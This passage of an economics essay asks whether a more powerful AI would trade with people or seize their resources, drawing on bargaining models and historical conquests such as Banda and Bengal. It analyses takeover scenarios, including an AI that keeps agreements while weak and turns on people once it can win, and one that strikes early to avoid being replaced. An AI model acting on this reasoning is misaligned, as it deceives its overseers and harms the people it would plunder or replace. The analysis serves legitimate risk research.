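An AI that could fight with cheap, replaceable machines would lose less in a war and could demand more. People could raise the most they might keep by making the AI lose more in a war. In the last row, people would do worse by fighting than by accepting nothing, so Fearon's argument guarantees that a deal exists but not that people would get anything from it.

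The share people get in a deal may also be too small to live on. Suppose people need 20 to survive and the AI's chance of winning is 0.9. The AI expects 85 from war and wouldn't accept less in a deal, so people could get at most 15. Accepting that would kill them, so they would do better to fight for their 10% chance. No split is acceptable to both sides, because Fearon's range depends on 15 being better than nothing, which it isn't for people who need 20.

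Drawing lots at odds of nine to one would spare both sides the losses from fighting. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result. Powell (2006) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that when parties go to war over something they can't divide, the underlying problem is that they can't make binding promises.

Even when two sides settle peacefully, they still spend resources on weapons, because each side's share depends on how well it would do in a war. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, two equal sides that split the prize according to their odds of winning spend as much on weapons as if they meant to fight. They spend less if they divide the gains from avoiding war equally, and less still under norms that give threats little weight. In an earlier article, Skaperdas found that parties without property rights can cooperate even if they meet only once, but that one can dominate the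 other.

### When power is about to shift

If a deal that both sides prefer to fighting almost always exists, wars need an explanation. Fearon finds essentially two consistent with both sides acting rationally. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. The second is that the two sides can't commit to keeping the deal.

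An expected change in power creates a commitment problem. Suppose people and an AI are contesting a prize that yields 100 in each of two periods. If they fight a war, each side loses 5 and the winner gets everything from then on. People would win a war today with probability 0.7, but by the next period the AI will be strong enough to win with probability 0.9.

If people fight today, they can expect 0.7 × 200 − 5 = 135. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole 100 today and 15 in the next period, when they will be in the weak position from the earlier example. Peace is worth at most 115 to them, so they fight.

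Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 100 today and 40 in the next period. People would get 140 instead of 135, and the AI would get 60 instead of the 55 it can expect from war. But once the AI is strong, it can get at least 85 by threatening to fight, and nothing makes it keep a promise to take only 60. People foresee this and don't accept the promise, so war happens even though both sides know exactly how strong the other is.

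The AI could be the side losing power. If it expected its developer to replace it soon with a different system, it would have the same reason to act early.

An AI whose power is growing has a reason to wait before taking resources. In the first example, with a discount factor of 0.95, an AI whose chance of success starts at 0.5 would gain 0.5 more per period by taking than by trading. That adds up to 10, which is less than the cost of 30. When its chance rises to 0.9, the gain adds up to 50, which is more than the cost. An AI might therefore trade honestly for years and then stop, without any change in what it wants. Its record of keeping agreements while it was weak would be poor evidence of what it would do later.

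Patience can also make war more attractive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that the rewards of war can compound, because gaining an advantage over an opponent today makes it easier to do better tomorrow. In the simplified two-period version in their survey, two equally strong rivals can either fight or settle and have to arm again in the next period. Fighting destroys part of the prize in both periods but eliminates the loser, so the winner no longer needs weapons.

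With an exponent of 1, both prefer war if it destroys less than this share of the prize:

| Weight on the next period | War is better if it destroys less than |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 20% |

The more the rivals care about the future, the more destruction they will accept to be rid of each other. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested this prediction in a laboratory experiment and found that open conflict became more likely as the future mattered more. The experiment can't show how an AI would behave, but it suggests that the effect isn't only a product of the equations.

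Equal strength matters in this example because an overwhelmingly strong AI might need few resources to defend itself against people. Eliminating them would then save it little, and its main reason to fight would be to take their resources. If people could build a rival AI, however, they could still force it to use more resources later, so it would have more to gain by disarming them.

### Would people trade with ants?

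A common objection to the idea that a superintelligence would trade with people is that people don't trade with ants. One critic of the online tool Krier built made this argument in 2025. He reasoned that if comparative advantage protected the weaker party, it would protect ants, yet people either take what ants have or leave them alone. He also pointed out that trade needn't be the stronger party's best option, which the hamburger example illustrates.

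In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2023) argued that ants could sell people many services, such as cleaning pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, checking walls for leaks, and chasing other insects off crops. People couldn't get most of these services by force. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and Grace guesses that $5 would be enough to hire them. She estimates that they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for that price, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour.

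Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Nobody can tell ants what the job is or that payment will follow, and an ant may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. An AI could talk to people, which would remove what she sees as the main obstacle to trade. She concedes that people may eventually have less to offer an AI than ants have to offer people, because ants can do many things that people can't, while an AI may eventually be able to do everything that people can.

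In the take-or-trade inequality, *g* is zero for ants, however useful they could be, because people can't communicate with them. The value of taking from them, *v*, is usually close to zero too, since they have only some soil and a few crumbs, so people leave most ants alone. But when a colony lives where someone wants to build a house, *v* is large, and *C* is low because the builder has already hired a bulldozer. If the ants could talk, they could sell their work, but a few dollars' worth of cleaning a day might not outweigh the value of the plot.

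Talking would also help the ants because, as Grace points out, a message as simple as "go over there and we won't kill you" would be useful to both sides. The builder would get the plot without destroying the colony and could go on hiring the ants. This is a bargain of Fearon's kind, in which the ants give up their home because they would lose a fight. It works only if they have somewhere else to go. An AI that wanted one valley could ask people to move, but if it wanted all the sunlight that reaches Earth, people would have nowhere to go.

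The critic is therefore right about the theorem, but ants are weak evidence for his conclusion. To show that an AI would take instead of trade, he would need to argue that *g* is small, *v* is large and *C* is low. He argues for the first two by saying that people would have nothing to offer that an AI couldn't easily make itself, and that their land, oxygen and energy would stand in the way of data centres and power stations. In his original post, he says much less about what an AI would lose by fighting people. Some readers also objected that Krier had been discussing AI at roughly human level, which would gain more from trade and be less likely to win a fight.

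One commenter on the critic's post offered mosquitoes as a counterexample. People could supply mosquitoes with stored cattle or pig blood if the mosquitoes agreed never to bite anyone again. Both species would gain, and the only obstacle is that mosquitoes can't make agreements. When someone answered that people may soon be able to kill every mosquito, the commenter replied that a rational person would still weigh the difficulty of eradication and the possible damage to ecosystems against the expense of supplying blood. Future technology might make eradication cheaper, but it would probably make blood cheaper too.

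Some invented numbers show when this reply works. Suppose the blood would cost $1 billion a year and eradication would cost $30 billion once. At a discount factor of 0.95, supplying blood forever costs the equivalent of $20 billion today, so trade is cheaper. If technology cuts both costs to a tenth, they become $2 billion and $3 billion, and trade is still cheaper.

Now suppose people could also gain $0.4 billion a year from using the wetlands where the mosquitoes live, but only if the mosquitoes were gone. Keeping the mosquitoes would then cost $1.4 billion a year, including the lost use of the land.

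| | Keeping the mosquitoes for ever | Eradicating them once |
|---|---|---|
| Today, if people don't want the land | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Both methods ten times cheaper | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Today, if people want the land | $28 billion | $30 billion |
| Both methods ten times cheaper | $10 billion | $3 billion |

Trade is still slightly cheaper than eradication today. After both technologies improve tenfold, eradication costs less than a third as much as coexistence, because the improvement lowers the cost of the blood but not the value of the land.

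In the discussion under his post, the critic said people are in the second position because an AI could use the space and energy they take up, whereas people want mosquitoes only to stop biting. The AI would have to remove people only once and would have those resources from then on. The commenter called it speculation to assume that killing would come to take few resources relative to trading. That is correct, and nobody knows what *C* would be for an AI, but the critic's argument doesn't need that assumption. If an AI wants the land, and the resources needed for trading and killing both fall at the same rate, killing will eventually take less than the land is worth.

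## Historical cases in which traders turned to seizure

Traders have turned to seizure when force became easier to use and the land kept its value. Economists have studied this most closely in the United States, where settlers and their governments first acquired most land through treaties and later fought for it much more often. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) ask why the two sides fought more and more if both preferred a settlement to violence. Their model resembles the take-or-trade inequality, but it also accounts for the effort and expense of negotiating.

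### The choice between negotiating and fighting

Benson (2006), in *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*, explains the model in words. In its simplest form, the same land changes hands whether the two sides negotiate or fight. If *F* is what fighting would cost them in total and *N* is what negotiating would cost them, then negotiating saves

$$S = F - N.$$

Suppose a war would cost the settlers 80 and a Native nation 60, while talks would cost each side 10. Negotiating would save them a total of 120. This saving, *S*, is the combined cost of war, as in Fearon's model, minus the combined cost of talks. The two sides are likely to fight only if *S* is negative. In Benson's fuller version, war and negotiation can leave the land in different hands, so *S* also shrinks when the attacker puts a higher value on what it could capture.

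The model therefore predicts more fighting when force gets easier to use or bargaining gets harder. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* applies this to the frontier. Eastern nations mostly farmed, and their neighbours recognised their land rights, so a buyer knew whom to pay. The Plains nations followed bison herds over long distances and found it harder to enforce a claim to any one area.

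The record of treaties and battles broadly fits. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. Many early disputes led to neither a treaty nor a battle. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of the article, notes that Native nations at first often gave up their claims when settlers moved in.

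Benson applies the same model to wars between Native nations. Horses spread slowly across the Plains, so the first groups to get them could fight and hunt with less effort than their neighbours. They also had more to gain by controlling bison territory. Wars over land began long before horses arrived. In about 1325, attackers killed around 500 villagers at Crow Creek in present-day South Dakota, as a colder, drier climate was pushing farming peoples south into one another's territory.

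### Who paid for the army

Anderson and McChesney put much of the blame for the later wars on the standing army. Before it existed, settlers who wanted land had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, which gave them a reason to look for a peaceful solution. A permanent federal army let them pass the cost of fighting to taxpayers elsewhere, and it created professional soldiers whose careers and budgets depended on war.

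Taxpayers also paid for treaties, so this argument needs refining. From 1790, federal law barred private citizens from buying land from Native nations, so the government bought it. Suppose a valley would cost 50 to buy and 80 to conquer.

| Who pays | Cost to settlers of buying | Cost to settlers of fighting | What settlers prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers pay for both | 50 | 80 | Buying |
| Taxpayers cover 90% of a war | 50 | 8 | Fighting |
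| Taxpayers cover 90% of a purchase | 5 | 80 | Buying |
| Taxpayers cover 90% of both | 5 | 8 | Buying |

The early republic was closest to the third row, and the period after the Civil War to the last. On these numbers, the army removes most of the settlers' reason to avoid war, but they still prefer to buy. War therefore needs some further cause, such as officers who want battles, or an army that the government would be paying for anyway, so that sending it to fight adds little expense.

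Sources also disagree about when the standing army arose. The American Conservative dates it to the years after the Civil War, and Reason to the Mexican War of the 1840s. Battles began to outnumber treaties in the 1840s, so an army that appeared after 1865 could explain the later surge in fighting but not the initial shift.

### How voluntary the treaties were

The number of treaties is a poor measure of peaceful trade because treaties were not ordinary sales. In *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, Kades argues that raid versus trade is a false dichotomy. He thinks the United States used whatever mix of purchase, trickery and threats would get the land most cheaply.

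The early United States had good reasons to avoid open war with Native Americans. In the 1670s, King Philip's War damaged or destroyed more than half the towns in Plymouth Colony and killed one in twelve of its men. In 1783, George Washington advised Congress that buying land would be cheaper than driving people off it. In 1792, Thomas Jefferson wrote that he would rather send troops against settlers intruding on Native land than pay for the war they might start.

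Kades illustrates the bargaining with a game in which peace is worth 10 in total and war destroys 8 of that. Each side can be tough or conciliatory, and they fight only if both are tough. The first number in each pair is the United States' payoff, and the second is the Native nation's.

| | Native nation is tough | Native nation is conciliatory |
|---|---|---|
| United States is tough | 2, 0 | 9, 1 |
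| United States is conciliatory | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

If either side is sure that the other will fight, it does best to give way. The Native nation would then get 1 instead of 0, and the United States would get 3 instead of 2. Neither side's threat to fight is credible on its own, so the outcome depends on which side can convince the other that it will fight. American negotiators bribed chiefs, displayed military strength and played groups off against one another. In Kades's view, these tactics brought the results much closer to 9 and 1 than to 3 and 7, usually without a battle.

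The law also strengthened the government's bargaining position. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that only the government could buy land from Native nations. Suppose a tract is worth 4 to the people living on it and 10 to settlers. Settlers competing for it would bid the price up towards 10, but a single buyer only has to offer a little more than 4. If that buyer can also threaten to take the land, it can offer less than 4. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) tested the effect of force on treaty terms and concluded that the government used its superior strength to reduce the prices it paid.

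The U.S. government had paid about $800 million for Native land by the twentieth century, or roughly 40 cents for each of the 1.9 billion acres in the contiguous states. From 1820, it charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre. Some nations got far less than 40 cents. In 1851, the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres for $1.41 million, or 6 cents an acre, and the government failed to pay as it had promised. When their crops failed in 1862, the Santee tried to take the land back. The army defeated them within about a month, and the government hanged 38 prisoners.

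Carlos, Feir and Redish (2021), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy*, place the treaties on a spectrum from free exchange to outright theft. One of the worst was signed in 1835, when treaties still outnumbered battles. The Cherokee were settled farmers in Georgia with well-defined property, and the raid-or-trade model predicts that such a society can sell its land in peace. After prospectors found gold on Cherokee land, a group without the nation's authority signed a treaty giving up the nation's territory. The nation protested that the treaty was invalid, but the army marched its people to what is now Oklahoma. A tally of treaties and battles would count this seizure as a treaty.

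At the other end of the period, the tally exaggerates the change. Congress ended treaty-making by law in 1871, partly because the House of Representatives resented having to fund agreements that only the Senate approved. Presidents and Congress went on acquiring land by order and statute, so the absence of treaties after 1871 reflects a change in legal procedure as well as a turn to force. The growth in the number of battles doesn't have this problem and remains the best evidence for Anderson and McChesney's account.

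### Disease, settlement and railways

Kades thinks disease did more than soldiers to transfer the land. By the estimates he cites, the Native population of New England fell from 70,000 in 1600 to fewer than 12,000 in 1675, and an epidemic in the 1630s cut the Mohawk from about 8,100 to 2,000. Settlers' farms and livestock also drove out the game Native people hunted, which made the nearby land less valuable to them and weakened their outside option. The number of deaths from disease is still disputed, and Carlos and colleagues note recent work arguing that earlier scholars overestimated the effects of disease.

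Disease explains low prices better than it explains the later wars. The worst epidemics in the East came long before 1840, and fighting remained the exception there for generations after them. Fearon's reasoning also implies that growing weakness alone should have led to worse treaties rather than more battles.

The political scientist Arthur Spirling scored the language of treaties and other agreements between the United States and Native Americans from 1784 to 1911 and found that it became harsher over the nineteenth century. Carlos and colleagues attribute the decline in Native bargaining power partly to the growth of the settler population, from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. They find that land passed to the United States faster where settlers had already moved into neighbouring counties.

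That finding suggests why bargaining might have broken down. Each sale brought settlers closer and made the next demand harder to refuse. The United States also reopened old agreements, so in some counties it acted on Native land five times. A promise to stop at the new border was therefore hard to trust, and Fearon's model shows how such promises can fail and lead to war.

In 1851, more than a hundred Native nations in California signed treaties under which they gave up about 66.5 million acres and kept 8.5 million. The U.S. Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost their land without compensation. One of California's senators explained that some of the reserved land held minerals and that the whole army could not have kept miners out. The government could use force against Native nations more easily than against its own voters.

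Railways raised the value of the land and brought more people to it. The Pacific Railroad Act of 1862 granted land along a route that crossed territory that Native nations still held, and committed the government to ending Native title there as quickly as possible. Part of the route in Nevada still crossed unceded land when workers finished the line in 1869.

The army grew in the same decades that railways reached the Plains, the settler population multiplied and the frontier moved into the territory of nomadic nations. Anderson and McChesney's explanation fits what happened, but comparing decades can't show how much of the violence was due to the army. Differences between places suggest that the value of the land mattered a great deal. In Michigan, only 651 of roughly 8,000 Native people moved west when the government pressed them to go. Carlos and colleagues think Native people there could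 resist because settlers wanted that land less than land elsewhere.

### The Dutch East India Company in the Banda Islands

In the early 1600s, nearly all the world's nutmeg came from the Banda Islands, in what is now eastern Indonesia. The Dutch East India Company began as one buyer among several. From 1602, it got some of the islands' leading men to sign contracts to sell only to the Dutch. The Bandanese went on selling to English and Asian merchants, who often offered better terms and brought the food the islands needed to import.

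The company could not enforce its contracts until 1621, when its governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded with nearly 2,000 men. Willard Hanna's history *Indonesian Banda* (1978) puts the population before the conquest at about 15,000, of whom perhaps 1,000 remained on the islands afterwards. The Dutch killed many of the others or deported them to Batavia, now Jakarta, and many more starved or fled. The company then divided the nutmeg groves among Dutch planters, who forced enslaved people from elsewhere to work them and had to sell the crop to the company at a fixed price.

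Before the conquest, the Bandanese had a good outside option because they could sell nutmeg to the company's rivals. Those sales threatened the high price of nutmeg in Europe, so the company stood to gain a monopoly as well as the groves by seizing the islands. It could replace the islanders' labor by buying enslaved people, but it still needed some of their knowledge, so it brought back a number of the deported Bandanese to teach the newcomers how to tend the trees.

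### The English East India Company in Bengal

The English East India Company traded in Bengal for about a century before it ruled there. Indian rulers were too strong to rob, and Indian buyers wanted few British goods, so the company paid for textiles mostly in silver. K. N. Chaudhuri's *The Trading World of Asia and the English East India Company* (1978) shows that precious metals made up well over half of what the company exported to Asia.

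In 1757, the company's army defeated the nawab, Bengal's ruler, at Plassey and put an ally on his throne. In 1765, after the company had won further victories, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Robert Clive, who had commanded at Plassey, sent the company's directors a forecast that Romesh Chunder Dutt reprints in *The Economic History of India under Early British Rule* (1902). Its figures are in lakhs, units of 100,000 rupees.

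| Clive's forecast for Bengal | Lakhs of rupees |
|---|---|
| Tax revenue | 250 |
| Civil and military costs | −60 |
| Allowance for the nawab | −42 |
| Tribute to the Mughal emperor | −26 |
| Left for the company | 122 |

The surplus was worth about £1.65 million a year. The company now used taxes from Bengal to buy the province's textiles, and for years sent it almost no silver. Dutt, a nationalist critic of British rule, reports that land revenue rose from £817,000 in the last year of the nawab's administration to £1.47 million in the company's first.

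Weavers also lost their bargaining power. They had been able to sell to Dutch, French or Asian merchants if the company offered too little, but its agents now forced many of them to work for it alone. William Bolts, a former company merchant, claimed in 1772 that these agents paid 15% to 40% less than the cloth would have fetched on the open market. Bolts had fallen out with the company and had reason to exaggerate, but the economic historian Om Prakash also describes a change from negotiation to coercion in the textile trade.

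Unlike the Dutch in Banda, the company wanted the population to stay where it was, because taxes and cloth depended on people's work. This did not guarantee that the company would leave them enough to live on. A famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, the governor from 1772, believed it had killed at least a third of the inhabitants, though the historian Rajat Datta argues the toll was much lower. Hastings also reported that the company collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768.

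Using force cost more than Clive had forecast. Military spending rose, and by 1772 the company was so short of money that it had to ask the British government for help. The government lent it £1.4 million the following year. Many of the company's employees had meanwhile made fortunes in Bengal, so, as with the American settlers, the people who gained most from conquest did not bear its full cost.

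### Villages that traded with armed caravans

A stronger party doesn't always turn to seizure. Peter Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007) examines west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century, when middlemen travelled inland in large armed caravans to get ivory, rubber and beeswax for European merchants on the coast. The producers lived in small villages, and no government could protect both sides. A caravan could have plundered many of the villages it visited.

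Leeson finds that producers protected themselves partly by keeping little in stock, so that a caravan attacking their village would get almost nothing. Because this also left them with nothing to sell, they asked the middlemen for goods on credit, and gathered the rubber or hunted the elephants only after receiving the goods.

Once a middleman had paid villagers in advance, he would lose his money if he killed them or drove them off. The villagers were weaker than he was, but their debt gave him a reason to keep them alive and protect them from other bandits.

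The evidence comes mostly from European travellers, who could describe how the trade worked but not how often caravans robbed villages instead. Leeson does not claim that violence disappeared. The method also depended on what the traders wanted. Rubber and beeswax were worth little to a caravan until someone had collected them, which the villagers knew how to do. But traders who wanted slaves could seize the villagers themselves.

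### How far the cases carry over to AI

In Banda and Bengal, the companies switched from trade to conquest once they could win, much like an AI that trades honestly until seizure is more likely to succeed. Two conquests can't show how common this is, and the caravans in Africa often kept trading even though they had superior force.

Whether the stronger side traded or seized depended heavily on what it wanted. Kades suggests that the French had more peaceful relations with Native nations than the British did because the French mainly wanted furs, and Native trappers were the best at supplying them. The British wanted farmland, which settlers could farm without the people already living there, just as the Dutch could bring in other workers to tend the nutmeg. An AI with enough robots to run its own farms and factories would have as little need for the people whose land it wanted. If it still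 depended on human workers, it would have more reason to behave like the company in Bengal, which kept people at work but set the terms.

All the parties in these cases were human, which limited what the conquerors could do. They fell ill, had to recruit and pay soldiers, and often relied on local allies. Before Plassey, Clive conspired with one of the nawab's commanders. An AI that fought with cheap machines might face few of these limits. Native nations remained dangerous opponents for about two centuries, whereas people might have much less time to adjust if an AI's power grew quickly. But the settlers' desire for land is not evidence that an AI would want it too.

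The American argument about who pays for war applies most directly to people who use AI. An AI acting for itself would have to weigh the loss of its own machines in a fight. A government or company could send machines to seize resources at taxpayers' expense, without risking soldiers' lives.

Leeson's villagers could protect themselves from seizure because they chose when to produce their goods. People could likewise withhold work that an AI needed from them until they were paid, but they couldn't withhold land or sunlight, which already exist.

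## What could keep a stronger AI from taking everything

An AI that took everything people have would lose whatever they might later have produced for it. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that this loss could restrain even an AI that is far stronger than people and gives their welfare no weight. The paper presents four cases, each of which removes a protection people had in the previous one. In all four, the AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own.

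### Punishing theft

In the mildest case, the AI can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can let the theft go, or they can spend resources to recover the zinc and punish the AI, for instance by fining it, limiting its electricity and compute, or cutting off its internet access.

Suppose the AI gains 5 from buying the zinc and 8 from stealing it unpunished, but loses 3 if people punish the theft. People lose 10 if they let the theft stand. If they would lose only 4 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they will do so, and the AI will buy the zinc because it foresees this. If they would lose 12, they will put up with the theft, and the AI will steal. To deter the AI, punishment therefore has to hurt it enough to make trade the better choice, and also has to hurt people less than the theft would.

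An AI could exploit this by stealing a little at a time. If punishing a theft would leave people 4 units worse off, they would tolerate a theft of 3 units, but ten such thefts would take 30. They would do better to punish the first theft if that prevented the other nine, but Thompson's game ends after one theft. He accepts that people might tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

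### Fleeing to a rival AI

Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but that equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. In each period, the local AI can trade, steal everything or skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. If it ever steals everything, people move part of their zinc production to a rival's area and never come back.

The AI never trades, because skimming brings in more. If it is patient enough, it also skims rather than steals, because stealing would drive away its future supply. Thompson calls this a "market for theft" and compares it to Charles Tiebout's 1956 theory of local government, in which residents choose among towns by moving.

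This protection lasts only while the rivals keep competing. According to Domar, Russian landowners also competed for peasants, until the government took away the peasants' right to move. AIs could likewise agree not to take in one another's people. Thompson lists collusion among the reasons people might have nowhere to go.

### Taxing instead of plundering

If a single AI dominates and people can't leave, it can trade, plunder or tax. Taxing means taking part of what people produce but leaving them enough to make producing worthwhile. In 1993, the economist Mancur Olson argued that a bandit who settles in one place does better by taxing the inhabitants than by robbing them of everything, because his income depends on what they produce. Olson called the bandit's stake in their output an "encompassing interest". Martin McGuire and Olson developed the idea further in 1996, and Thompson applies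 it to AI.

Let *S* be what the AI gets by plundering in the first period. In each later period it gets only *s*, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce. Taxing yields *T* in every period. With a discount factor of *d*, the AI taxes if

$$\frac{T}{1-d} \ge S + \frac{ds}{1-d}.$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and rearranging gives

$$d \ge \frac{S-T}{S-s}.$$

Suppose plunder yields 10 now and 2 in each later period, while taxing yields 6 every period. By taxing, the AI gives up 4 now to gain 4 in every later period, so it taxes if its discount factor is at least (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 0.5. The same formula applies when an AI with rivals chooses whether to skim, except that *s*, the yield in later periods, is low because people have left.

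Thompson expects an AI to be very patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that might lose its position has less reason to preserve what it controls. If its discount factor is 0.9 and a rival has a 45% chance of driving it out each period, a gain next period counts for only 0.9 × 0.55, or 0.495, of the same gain now, which is just low enough for the AI to plunder. So although rival AIs give people somewhere to flee, they can also make each AI more likely to steal.

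Some researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the short term, since such AIs should be less inclined to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire by making a powerful AI plunder instead of tax. His warning applies to an AI that is already dominant. If an AI still has to spend resources on conquest before it gains anything, caring only about the short term gives it less reason to try.

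The formula doesn't show how much an AI that taxed people would leave them. Suppose people would produce 24 units if untaxed and would cut production in proportion to the tax rate.

| Tax rate | People produce | AI takes | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 50% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI collects the most at a rate of 50%. If people needed 8 units for their upkeep, that rate would kill them. The AI could lower the rate to 42%, which would leave them 8 units and bring in 5.8, so it would collect only slightly less by keeping its workers alive. It would have no such reason to feed people who were too old or ill to work, unless letting them die made everyone else produce less.

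Thompson also suggests that an AI might limit its own power, for instance by promising never to take more than a fixed share. Some rulers have done this to encourage their subjects to invest. But nobody could make the AI keep its promise, so people could rely on the promise only as long as the AI would lose more in future output than it would gain by breaking it.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so what people could produce afterwards doesn't affect its choice. He borrows the solution from Leeson's model, in which African villagers kept little in stock and asked traders to pay first.

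People first decide whether to build up a large stock of zinc to sell or make only enough for their own use. The AI then steals from them, trades with them or ignores them. If they have no stock to sell, the AI can trade only by paying now and waiting for delivery. Suppose the AI's payoffs are as follows.

| | People have stock to sell | People have only enough for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| AI steals | 10 | 1 |
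| AI trades | 6 | 6, after a delay |
| AI ignores them | 3 | 3 |

The AI steals any stock that people have to sell. When there is none, theft is its worst option, because it could use its time and energy better elsewhere. It then pays in advance for zinc, as long as the delay doesn't reduce the zinc's value from 6 to below 3, and otherwise leaves people alone. People therefore do best to produce only for themselves until the AI pays.

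Thompson's payoffs don't support his claim that people become worse off with each case. A dominant AI that taxes people gives them nothing in return, while an AI that pays in advance gives them the best outcome they can get in the model. They do this well only because Thompson doesn't let this AI use threats. An AI strong enough to take everything could threaten to kill anyone who failed to produce a surplus, so people could no longer safely choose to live on their own production.

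People might also break their promise to deliver the zinc. In the model, they keep it because the AI would otherwise seize what little they have, but the payoffs leave out the work of making the zinc. Suppose the payment is worth 8 to people, the work lowers their payoff by 3, and the AI could seize only 1. They would get 5 by delivering and 7 by cheating, so the AI would expect them to cheat and wouldn't pay. It could threaten a harsher punishment, but an AI that can punish people for not delivering can also force them to work without pay.

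### If the AI can do better without people

All four cases depend on the AI wanting what people produce. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote, using comparative advantage. He argues that even if the AI could make zinc more efficiently than people, its computing capacity would have better uses, such as interstellar engineering or designing microscopic machines. It would therefore leave zinc production to people, whose output would be the tax base it wants to preserve.

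The footnote includes the compute the AI saves by leaving the work to people, but not the land and energy that people use. Suppose people's zinc is worth 6 per period to the AI, while machines could use the same land and energy to produce output worth 9. People may still have a comparative advantage in making zinc, but the AI gets 3 less per period by keeping them.

If the AI removes people and uses their land and energy for machines, at a one-time cost of 40, its payoff is 9/(1 − *d*) − 40.

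| Discount factor | Plunder | Tax | Replace | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.3 | 10 | −25 | Plunder |
| 0.9 | 28 | 60 | 50 | Tax |
| 0.95 | 48 | 120 | 140 | Replace |
| 0.99 | 208 | 600 | 860 | Replace |

The extra 3 a period adds up to 30 at a discount factor of 0.9, which is less than the cost of 40, but it adds up to 60 at 0.95. The AI taxes people only if its discount factor is between 0.5 and 0.925. Thompson relies on the AI's patience to prevent plunder, but a very patient AI has the most to gain from replacing people.

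An AI that taxes people today may also replace them later. At 0.9, it would do so as soon as better robots brought the cost below 30.

Uncertainty about the machines would give people some protection. Suppose an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would be left with nothing if it removed people and the machines then failed. It would replace people only if it was at least 89% sure that the machines would work. But it could probably become that sure by testing the machines in one region first.

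If machines could produce only 5 from the land and energy, the AI would never replace people, however patient it was. Thompson's argument therefore works if the AI gets more from people, after their upkeep, than it could get from any other use of the same resources, which comparative advantage doesn't guarantee.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires enforcement, exit and patience all to fail. But at 0.95 the AI is patient, and its patience is why it replaces people. Being able to leave might save people's lives if a rival AI had a use for them, but it wouldn't deter an AI that wanted their land, because the AI would get the land without a fight when they left. An expected penalty of 25 would still deter the AI by raising the one-time cost from 40 to 65, more than the 60 it would gain. But Thompson assumes in his other three cases that people are too weak to punish the AI.

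### Enslaved people and an indifferent AI

Thompson sees enslavement as a variant of taxation. An AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education if this let it extract more from them in the long run, and it wouldn't torture them if torture reduced their output. He concludes that the AI's self-interest would protect people from gratuitous cruelty.

An owner's interest in output wouldn't protect workers from cruelty that makes them produce more. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the threat of punishment makes people work harder, and more productive employers use more force. The owner's interest also doesn't guarantee that any particular workers will survive. The Dutch East India Company wanted the Banda Islands to keep producing nutmeg, but it killed or removed most of the islanders and brought in enslaved people to replace them.

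An AI might instead need nothing from people and harm them only as a side effect, for instance through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop. He cites Ronald Coase's 1960 article on how two sides can bargain over such harm if agreements are cheap to make and enforce. Thompson adds that people have more reason to find a way to pay when the harm is greater.

People may have a reason to compensate the AI for cleaning up its pollution but too little to offer it. Suppose the pollution would do people 100 units of harm, and the AI would give up 10 units of value to clean it up. A deal would be easy if people had something the AI valued at more than 10. But this AI is self-sufficient, so everything they could offer might be worth only 2 to it. Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight raises the same difficulty. And if people did have something the AI wanted, it would have a reason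 to threaten pollution it wouldn't otherwise have caused.

### Whether an AI would create a more powerful one

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans, offers a different reason why an AI might not take everything. Gans adds an AI to Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle, a model in which the strong take from the weak. If the AI is stronger than every person and can always use more resources, it takes everything.

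Gans then supposes that the AI starts with no strength and has to spend resources to gain it. Suppose five people, from weakest to strongest, own 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 units. To become strong enough to rob each in turn, the AI must spend 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. It can use what it has already taken for each step, so it ends up with everything. If it needed to spend 7 units to rob the fourth person, it would have only 6 by then and would have to stop. Gans shows that the AI takes everything if the first increase in strength requires no resources and each increase brings in more than it uses up.

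He is hopeful because an AI may need help to become stronger. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that to become powerful it must create one that specialises in acquiring power. A paperclip-making AI that did this would face the same danger that people face when they create AI. The specialist would be stronger than its creator and would take its resources too, leaving it with no paperclips. The paperclip AI would therefore create AIs to do research but not to seek power.

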